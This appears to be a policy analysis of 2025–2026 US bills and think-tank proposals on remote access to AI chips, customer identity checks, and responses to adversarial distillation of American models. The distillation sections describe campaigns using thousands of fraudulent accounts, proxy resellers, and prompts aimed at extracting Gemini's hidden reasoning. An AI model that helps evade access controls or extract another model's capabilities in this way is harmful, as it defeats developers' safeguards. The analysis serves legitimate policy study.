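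### The Remote Access Security Act

In April 2025, after investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China recommended controlling remote access to data centers, computing clusters, and models trained on American chips. Taken literally, the recommendation would go well beyond rented hardware to cover nearly every frontier model, including many Chinese ones.

The committee also concluded that DeepSeek had very likely collected answers from American models to build its own. It described employees using aliases, buying dozens of accounts and hiding their payments behind a network of international bank accounts. The committee asked that a federal agency write security standards to help developers protect their models against such copying and other threats, but it did not recommend that developers verify their customers.

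Representative Mike Lawler had introduced the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, earlier that month. A similar bill had died in the Senate in 2024. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported that the new bill cleared committee by 51 votes to 0 and passed the House by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. Its definition has four main parts:

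- a foreign person gains access to an item subject to US export jurisdiction
- the access is through "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service"
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The existing statute's definition of "foreign person" excludes citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees and companies incorporated in the United States. A Chinese student in Ohio would usually count as foreign, although the 2024 draft would have treated her as a US person while she lived there. The definition would also exclude a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary, so the bill has the same gap as S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024.

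H.R. 2683 would give BIS the power to require licenses for remote access to controlled items and to impose penalties, but a provider's duties would depend on the rules BIS wrote. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) overstated the bill's effect by describing it as prohibiting foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items without a license. The law firm Baker McKenzie more accurately described it as authorizing the extension of existing controls if the Secretary makes the required determination.

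The bill does not require providers to verify customers' identities, but a license requirement for foreign customers would in practice force providers to find out who is foreign. The definition also covers access on a "negligent" basis, though it isn't clear whether this refers to the provider's negligence or the user's. If BIS could penalize a provider for carelessly letting in a foreign customer, the provider would have a strong reason to keep evidence of its checks. The bill does not change the standard of intent for criminal cases.

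Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, including the risk the rules address and their likely economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval.

Four senators, Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, introduced a narrower bill with the same name in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, differs from the House bill on most of the points that determine whom BIS could regulate:

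| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item subject to US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there |
| Connection | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
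| User's location | Away from the item | Away from the item and outside the United States |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The Senate bill would partly close the Delaware gap, because its coverage depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. BIS could restrict the subsidiary if its engineers logged in from Shenzhen but not from Ohio. The provider would therefore need to know who owned the customer and where the customer's employees were.

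S. 3519 also gives examples of serious risks, including training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, using tools designed for offensive hacking, and conducting surveillance that undermines human rights. Commerce would have a year to publish recommendations on implementing the law, including ways to protect the privacy and reduce the costs of companies that apply for licenses.

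Neither bill appears to have become law. In August 2026, the bill-tracking website PolicySoup still listed the House bill as being with the Senate banking committee (*H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*).

Commerce then acted on its own. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported on November 16 that the department had released an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. Dille called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that the rule closes a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced AI chips remotely despite limits on physical sales. Megaspeed International, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is one of the companies suspected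 of selling such access.

Commerce evidently believed that existing law let it restrict at least some remote access. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite H.R. 2683 as evidence that the House thought BIS needed a new power to restrict such access.

### Rented chips or every API request

An engineer in Shenzhen might use an API to query an American company's model that runs on advanced chips in Virginia. Whether H.R. 2683 would let BIS require a license for this depends on what "access" to an "item" means.

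On a broad reading, the House bill would cover the engineer, who is a foreign person using the internet while the chips processing the question are somewhere else. The bill mentions cloud computing only as one example of a network connection, so it doesn't require the customer to rent a server. The model itself may also count as an item, since export law covers software, and a person who uses a program over the internet plausibly accesses it even without obtaining a copy. Commerce used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, so it is reasonable to think they can apply to models.

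On a narrow reading, the engineer has access only to the answers. He can't choose what software the chips run, inspect the model's weights or use the machine for anything else. If sending a request counted as access to the hardware behind it, a foreigner reading an American news website would be accessing its server. The House probably did not mean to regulate that. Supporters of the bill mostly talked about Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy, and BIS has long distinguished between transferring an item and using it to provide a service.

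BIS could act only after the Secretary determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk, which weakens the objection about the news website. Congress might reasonably have given BIS a broad power and relied on that condition to limit it. The House bill seems broad enough for BIS to attempt a rule on API access, but a company challenging the rule in court would have a serious argument.

The Senate bill's scope is much clearer. It uses NIST's definition of infrastructure as a service, under which customers can run software of their choice, so the bill would cover rented servers but not an ordinary model API.

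The January 2026 chip rule slightly complicates this distinction. In the preamble, BIS described infrastructure as a service as "including AI model training and inference." Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, as happens when someone uses a model API. But customers can also run their own models on rented machines, so the phrase does not show that BIS considers every model API to be infrastructure as a service.

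The difference affects how many people companies would have to check. Few foreign customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but far more might send prompts to one. Even if BIS required licenses only for certain Chinese organizations, a developer would still need a way to recognize them among its customers, which neither bill specifies.

### Representative Gottheimer's draft and the bill that followed

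A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer would have explicitly required cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated January 11, the day before the House passed H.R. 2683. It is five pages long, and the space for its bill number is blank.

The draft would give Commerce 180 days to write rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" used the service, the provider would also have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. This reporting duty would be much broader than the one for banks, because it would apply even if the customer had done nothing suspicious.

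"Specified foreign entity" is a term from the tax code, which denies certain energy tax credits to such companies. It covers entities controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or by their citizens, as well as companies on several US government lists. A Chinese toy manufacturer renting a server for its website could qualify. According to the draft's title, its purpose is to find out whether such entities are using American data centers to train AI models, but its operative text would require a notification regardless of how they used the service.

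To apply this definition, a provider would need to know who controlled its customers, but the draft does not mention beneficial owners or explain what "associated with" means. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company might be associated with a specified foreign entity without being a foreign customer. The provider might then have to notify the government about a company whose identity it had no duty to verify.

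Commerce would work with the intelligence agencies and CISA to determine whether a customer from a specified foreign entity was using the service for malicious cyber activity. It would have to bar the customer only if it found such activity, and training a competing AI model would not be enough. Commerce would report to Congress every year on how customers used IaaS products and what percentage of them were specified foreign entities. It would also study with CISA whether providers could screen out malicious customers in advance.

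The draft leaves many details to Commerce. It sets no standard of proof, record-keeping period or penalty, and it defines IaaS only by spelling out the abbreviation. It also assigns the work to an "Under Secretary for Industry and Commerce," an office that does not exist. Gottheimer presumably meant the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS.

There is no sign that the draft ever received a bill number. In June 2026, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, announced a different bill with a related aim, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026). According to the official U.S. House of Representatives record, they introduced it as H.R. 9546 on June 30, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would amend the Stored Communications Act, and its official title refers to "exceptions for notifications" to the government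 about specified foreign entities.

In *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), Gottheimer's office explained that the bill would let cloud companies "voluntarily report" suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Companies that do so now risk violating the Stored Communications Act. The bill would therefore answer one of the main objections to the 2024 draft, but it would not require companies to report.

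In the same press release, Moolenaar described the bill differently, saying it would require cloud companies to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users." Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also reported that the bill would require know-your-customer rules. But the article was probably based on the older text, because its description closely follows the title of Gottheimer's January draft and it called the bill untitled and unnumbered. The official title of H.R. 9546 and the explanation from Gottheimer's office both point to voluntary reporting rather than mandatory identity checks.

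## 2026: policy papers after the distillation disclosures

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that other organizations were copying their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers. The remote-access bills in Congress mostly concerned Chinese companies renting chips, but this kind of copying requires only API accounts. Think tanks and congressional investigators therefore began to pay more attention to the people buying access from developers.

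Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. The stronger model can also clean up training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. Developers routinely distill their own models. Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Distillation is adversarial when a rival does it without permission. The rival never obtains the original model's weights, so it can't copy the whole model, but it can speed up or skip some stages of building its own.

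### What the three developers disclosed

OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China on February 12. It accused employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek of evading its access restrictions through "obfuscated third-party routers" and writing code to collect answers automatically, according to passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI also argued that copies of a model's capabilities often lack its safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. A copy might then help with dangerous biology or chemistry that the original would refuse to discuss.

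Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The senders apparently wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time. It attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies "globally" and did not link them to China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) and Mahmood's testimony for the America First Policy Institute, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), nevertheless cite Google's report as evidence against Chinese companies.

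The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million), and DeepSeek (over 150,000). MiniMax concentrated on coding and software tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, write out its reasoning step by step, and suggest censor-safe replies to politically sensitive questions.

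Anthropic did not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests. IAPS counts those accounts among the 24,000. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not specify how the two figures overlap.

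The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an honest small business could easily reach. A rule that checked only a developer's biggest spenders might therefore miss most of these accounts, even though the laboratories behind them were very large customers.

Anthropic identified the laboratories after they had signed up, using IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most.

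In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of a larger campaign involving about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quoted Anthropic as calling it the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba the same month.

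Some Chinese companies had legal access and did not need false accounts. The Atlantic Council cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A passport check would do little to screen such customers, because the provider needs to know who owns the company.

### Checking owners and resellers

Of the main policy papers, the Atlantic Council article comes closest to proposing an identity mandate. It recommends that every AI reseller and corporate customer in the chain be subject to "Know Your Vendor" requirements and have to disclose its beneficial owners. The idea comes from the think tank's research on spyware companies, which set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls at home. Requiring every corporate buyer to name its owners would cover new subsidiaries that a list of banned companies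 does not yet include, although they might give false information.

The word "requirements" suggests a binding duty, but the article does not specify who would collect the disclosures, what share of ownership would count, whether anyone would check the answers, or what the penalties would be. "Know Your Vendor" is also ambiguous, because a reseller is both a vendor to its customers and a customer of the developer. Either side might have to investigate it. Individuals appear to be exempt, which would give a proxy network a reason to open its accounts in individuals' names.

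As a first step, the Atlantic Council suggests expanding the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Affiliates Rule, which applies Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. But BIS had suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

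*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an episode that strengthens the argument for knowing more about customers. In June 2026, the government required licenses before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Better records might have let it keep serving Americans, but only if it had already checked their nationality.

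CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) proposes only voluntary customer checks by American developers. The think tank had recommended customer checks on large users of computing power in 2023. Under the new proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would work with industry on best practices, which could include guidance on "enterprise customer verification." The guidance would mainly help smaller developers that lack strong defenses. CNAS does not specify which documents developers should ask for or whether they should identify beneficial owners.

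CNAS proposes treating foreign resellers more harshly. BIS would add a foreign routing service, which forwards customers' requests to several companies' models, to the Entity List only if it lacked adequate KYC controls and investigators had also identified it as a conduit for copying. BIS would also advise American providers to look closely at any new reseller that shared staff, payment channels or infrastructure with a listed one.

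This would put commercial pressure on resellers to check their customers, but it might not end their access to American models. CNAS acknowledges that BIS does not currently treat answers from an API as items it controls, so an American developer might still be able to serve a listed reseller.

IAPS recommended in March that NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, explore a framework of "minimum standards" for defending against distillation. The framework would cover access controls, monitoring, prevention and response. The memo doesn't mention identity checks, though access controls could include them. It also doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the standards. Adopting a NIST framework is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

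### Refusing named companies

Most of the binding measures in these papers are sanctions and trade restrictions that would require American companies to refuse certain customers.

CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency over adversarial distillation under IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions. The government could then prohibit American cloud and AI companies from serving designated foreign companies. It would start with full blocking sanctions on the resellers involved in documented campaigns and a narrower ban on services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued copying, full sanctions would extend to them and to any company they owned at least half of. CNAS first presents the order as sufficient authority to stop American companies from answering a designated company's requests, but later writes that such designations "could not fully prohibit" this unless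 Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act. A company could also challenge the order in court under IEEPA's protection for informational materials.

Just Security published a similar plan with three phases. The first would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. In the second, a new order would prohibit American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for AI training. That order would not by itself stop a developer from selling them answers through an API, which is how they copied the models. The third phase, a complete ban on business with the laboratories, would come only if they didn't change their behavior. The article argues for moving gradually because immediate sanctions might provoke retaliation, such as Chinese limits on mineral exports, and would leave the United States with less to bargain with.

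IAPS also recommended considering the three laboratories for the Entity List, along with sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law covers significant theft of trade secrets and significant support for such theft, so it might apply to proxy services. But the government would first have to establish that a large collection of a model's answers can be a trade secret, which IAPS calls a novel interpretation.

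In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP asks Congress to treat adversarial distillation as industrial espionage. A State Department bureau would refer suitable cases to prosecutors, and BIS would evaluate the same three laboratories for the Entity List. Its proposed definition of adversarial distillation covers getting around a developer's "identity-verification requirements," using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training a competing model, and any one of these would be enough. The committee would therefore penalize people who evade identity checks but would not require developers to run them. The definition also has no minimum scale, so on its face it would cover a small startup that trained a competing model on a few hundred answers.

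The House Select Committee on the CCP also recommends requiring American cloud companies to get a license before giving Chinese customers access to controlled AI chips. The companies would therefore have to find out which customers were Chinese. The report argues that remote access to "model capability" should also be treated like an export, but the licenses it recommends cover only chips.

### Sharing information and securing laboratories

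A proxy network can spread its requests across several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. CNAS proposes an industry forum where companies would share technical signs of copying. To compare suspicious prompts without revealing their contents, members could convert each prompt into a hash, a short code computed from the text, and check for matches. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would issue guidance that such sharing doesn't violate antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers. The forum would be voluntary and would exclude personal information about legitimate users.

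Toner also asked for antitrust guidance. She had heard in private conversations that company lawyers recommended limiting cooperation for fear of liability. But she opposed measures aimed at distillation alone, warning that they could restrict how American companies sell their products or divert resources from more serious threats, such as Chinese use of American AI for cyberattacks. Many of the ways to limit copying would also mistakenly flag legitimate customers.

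Mahmood recommended a government task force, coordinated by the National Security Agency, to share threat information and spread good practices. He also suggested letting the Department of War set binding security standards for all large American AI developers, which could include a duty to report attempted breaches by hostile states. The standards would protect secrets and model weights, and he did not mention customer identity in describing them. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report a distillation campaign, since the copiers use ordinary accounts and don't break into its systems.

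The second IAPS memo, *AI Distillation Attacks: Executive and Congressional Action Can Go Further* (2026), responds to a White House memorandum and to the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a sanctions bill then in the House. It recommends that the government consider distillation when deciding on chip exports and remote access to chips, and disclose which legal powers it would use against those who copy models. It also proposes amendments on information sharing and trade secrets, and a ban on federal agencies using models from the foreign companies the bill targets. None of the amendments would require a developer to verify its customers.

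Few of these proposals would give American developers a binding duty to identify people:

| Source | Who would have new duties | Binding? | Customer identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Cloud companies and government agencies | Yes | Indirectly, through licenses for Chinese cloud customers |
| Mahmood | Large AI developers and government agencies | Security standards would be | No |
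| IAPS, March memo | Companies dealing with sanctioned laboratories | Sanctions would be; the status of the NIST standards is unclear | Possibly, under "access controls" |
| IAPS, second memo | Mainly federal agencies | The amendments would be | No |
| CNAS | US providers refusing designated companies | Sanctions would be; guidance and information sharing would not | Voluntary checks by developers; pressure on foreign resellers |
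| Atlantic Council | AI resellers and their corporate customers | Apparently | Yes, including owners |

Developers also have commercial defenses. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to study how a developer might respond to copying. One strategy is for the developer to threaten to distill its own model, which makes copying less attractive to a competitor.

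### Fraud or theft

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation itself is not theft. Copyright does not protect a model's answers unless a human contributed enough to them, and collecting answers does not copy a patented method. The trade-secret argument is stronger because a network of false accounts can learn more than an ordinary customer could, but a legitimate customer could still have obtained each answer. Treating answers as the developer's property could also hurt American open-source developers. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that his own institute distilled its Olmo models partly from closed ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

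Sokhansanj wants the government to concentrate on fraudulent access. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally doesn't punish customers just for breaking a company's terms of service, but it may apply when a banned customer returns under a false name or uses someone else's credentials. Identity checks could make such cases easier to prove, because a customer who passed one with another person's documents would have evaded a restriction on access as well as broken a rule about use. Sokhansanj supports information sharing and an antitrust exemption to protect it, but does not propose mandatory identity checks.

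### How much a rival gains

Nobody outside the laboratories has measured how much the disclosed campaigns improved their models. Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published evidence of the copying, not of the resulting improvement. Toner thought the scale of the effort suggested at least some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. She also credited their own scientists and engineers with innovation.

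CNAS uses the volume of text as a clue. It cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune its R1 model. CNAS writes that the copied text would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three laboratories. In fact, an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The actual shares were also very unequal. If all exchanges were of similar length, the estimate implies:

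| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |

The comparison is therefore fairly strong for MiniMax and weak for DeepSeek, the company that worried Washington most. Sokhansanj similarly argues that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been close to normal industry practice, since it had by far the fewest exchanges yet had built some of China's most powerful models.

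Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of collecting answers from OpenAI's models too. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value, because a few thousand expertly graded solutions to hard problems might be more useful for training than millions of routine answers.

The other evidence is indirect. CNAS argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for something useless, and quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts." It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI showing that publicly available distilled models improved on particular benchmarks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) found Chinese research papers on distilling advanced reasoning and avoiding detection,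 many by authors linked to the military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These papers are good evidence of intent and possible military uses, but they don't show how much better the resulting models are.

Mahmood conceded that the overall effect is hard to estimate. But he noted that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and thought independent innovation was unlikely to produce such a steady gap. The argument is weak, because published research, hiring and a lasting shortage of chips could also keep the gap fairly steady.

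IAPS acknowledged two reasons to doubt how much distillation helps a weaker model. The stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with the weaker model's earlier training, and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The second reason is less convincing now that Anthropic has disclosed that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

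A direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outside researchers don't have. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles, but this could result from distillation or from companies putting their limited resources into commercially useful skills.

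Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study the problem before Congress adopts stronger measures. CAISI would examine whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards survive it, whether freely downloadable models already offer the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. CNAS also wants more experiments but thinks the government already has enough evidence to act. Both support fighting fraudulent accounts and sharing information about them, which is justified even if the gains from copying are modest. Requiring millions of legitimate customers to prove their identity would need stronger evidence that copying matters and that the checks would stop it.

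## 2026: bills in Congress and action by the executive branch

The federal government responded to the distillation disclosures mostly with threats of sanctions, offers to share information, and advice for developers. The two most detailed House bills, one on foreign copying and one on catastrophic risks, would not require AI developers to verify their customers' identities. The government came closest to requiring identity checks in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models and the company could not tell which customers the restriction covered.

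### What counts as an attack under H.R. 8283

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, 2026, with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee on China, as cosponsor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) protects "closed-source" models, meaning those whose American owners keep the weights private and provide access under terms of service. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting such a model's capabilities without authorization to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions; use false or unauthorized credentials; or break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's answers to develop another model. These three tests are much like those in the definition that Moolenaar's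 committee recommended the same month.

The bill does not mention identity checks anywhere else. A developer that ran none would get the same protection, because false credentials or a breach of the developer's terms would be enough to qualify for it.

A developer can see the questions sent to its model but not any training later done with the answers on someone else's machines. The bill therefore lets officials infer their purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the questions, a focus on particular capabilities, several accounts acting together, or a match with another model's development schedule. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is evidence of this kind.

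The penalties apply to "entities of concern." A foreign company qualifies if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Russia or another country that the Secretary of State designates, or if it acts under the direction of such a company. Any foreign company also qualifies if it conducts an extraction attack. A French startup that trained a model on an American model's answers, in breach of the developer's terms, could therefore face the same sanctions as DeepSeek.

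The bill is less clear about American subsidiaries. It covers "any foreign person or entity" and defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a "United States person," but it does not define that term. The bill covers a Chinese laboratory's Delaware subsidiary if "foreign" modifies only "person," but may not if "foreign" also modifies "entity."

The bill has a separate category for proxy services. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts that let entities of concern use models the owner's location rules would otherwise block. The bill exempts services that disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression. An American reseller running the same business would not meet the definition, which gives proxy networks a reason to set up in the United States.

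### From investigation to sanctions

The State Department, working with other agencies that oversee exports, would have 180 days to identify the attackers and account networks. As far as possible, it would also count attempted attacks in the previous two calendar years and locate the networks' offices and data centers. It would also assess the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days of enactment and update them annually for three years. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls this investigation valuable because the public evidence comes mostly from the companies whose models were copied and doesn't show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation.

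The State Department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The bill attaches no penalty to being listed, and the penalties would come from existing powers.

The committee of agencies that manages the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add attackers, account networks, and companies at least half owned by them. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for conduct after the State Department completes its first assessment. Read literally, the requirement would not cover the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 unless the laboratories continued them after the assessment. This limit may be meant to give the laboratories a chance to stop, or it may be a drafting mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its partner agencies could still list the laboratories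 under their existing powers.

The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to use IEEPA to block the property of any entity of concern that the investigation identified, including for earlier attacks. Just Security supports making these sanctions optional, which fits its earlier plan for gradual pressure.

### What developers would have to do

H.R. 8283 would not require developers to verify customers, keep records about them or report them. Developers could choose whether to take part in the investigation and whether to tell Commerce about attacks through a confidential channel. Commerce would publish best practices for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. These practices might include identity checks, but developers would not have to follow them.

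The confidential channel has a legal weakness because the bill does not mention the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may tell the government about their customers without legal process. A developer could probably describe an attacker's methods safely, but its lawyers might object to handing over the names and payment details on the attacker's accounts. The Gottheimer and Moolenaar bill on voluntary notifications is meant to solve a similar problem for cloud companies.

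Sanctions would require companies to refuse designated customers. Just Security expects that adding the laboratories to the Entity List would lead cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms to do more screening, and that blocking sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licenses. Companies can easily screen for a designated laboratory's name, but the laboratories in the disclosed campaigns used other people's accounts, and a company can violate sanctions without knowing whom it is serving. A cautious developer might therefore ask for more identification, but the bill would let the developer decide how much.

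### Objections to the bill

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but wants several amendments. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects mainly to basing federal sanctions on a company's terms of service. Those terms differ between providers, change often, and prohibit many things that pose little security risk. She would allow sanctions only for intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

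The bill addresses part of this objection by counting only terms that specifically prohibit using a model's answers to develop another model, so a customer who broke a rule on spam would not qualify. A foreign university group that trained a small model on those answers might still qualify, because the bill, like the Select Committee's definition, has no minimum scale.

Her amendment would also make developers' identity checks more important, because a customer commits account fraud by lying, and copiers would have little need to lie to a developer that asks only for a phone number and a payment card. One drawback is that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that signed up under its own name would no longer count as an attacker, however many answers it collected.

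Maldonado also worries about the public list, because the government would probably rely on AI companies' own reports to decide whom to name. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. The bill would make this difficult, because the State Department could not publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. The accusing company could therefore keep much of the evidence secret. A name could stay on the list for up to five years, and the bill provides no procedure for contesting a listing.

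Maldonado proposes two further amendments to keep the bill from covering certain activities. One would expressly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. The other would explain how the bill applies to the government's own AI work. The Defense Department wants models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 percent of relevant military questions. She sees pressure to use training to get around those refusals. She thinks distilling a lawfully licensed model is different from fraud but wants the bill to make that distinction explicit.

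The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on April 22. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

### The White House memorandum and voluntary standards

The day after the committee vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by the office's director, Michael Kratsios. It describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, run by foreign entities based mainly in China. According to Just Security, the memorandum commits the administration to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate their defenses, and develop best practices with them. The administration would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

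None of these commitments requires a developer to check who its customers are. A White House memorandum could hardly create that duty without a statute authorizing it.

IAPS points out that NSTM-4 also recognizes legitimate distillation, including by companies that release open models and by customers who pay for permission to fine-tune with a model's answers. Any best practices would have to allow for this, because a developer that treated every bulk collection of answers as suspicious would flag customers who had paid for that permission.

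The early follow-up was mostly diplomatic. Just Security cites a report that the State Department told American diplomats on April 24 to warn foreign governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

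Congress also considered a voluntary approach. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, October 22, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill by Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harrigan argued that copying lets those countries stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of the cost.

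NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-source developers rely on. The bill covers foreign people and organizations with headquarters in the four countries, as well as those working under the direction of companies based there, and NIST's director could designate others. A developer that wanted to apply the standards to these entities would need to know who controlled its customers. NIST would therefore have good reason to address identity checks, though developers would not have to run them.

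A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China takes a similar approach, with recommendations under headings such as "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction." But the investigation was mainly about identifying models rather than users. The committees examined why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash adopt Chinese models, and found that much of this use is hard to track because other companies can rename a model and build it into their products.

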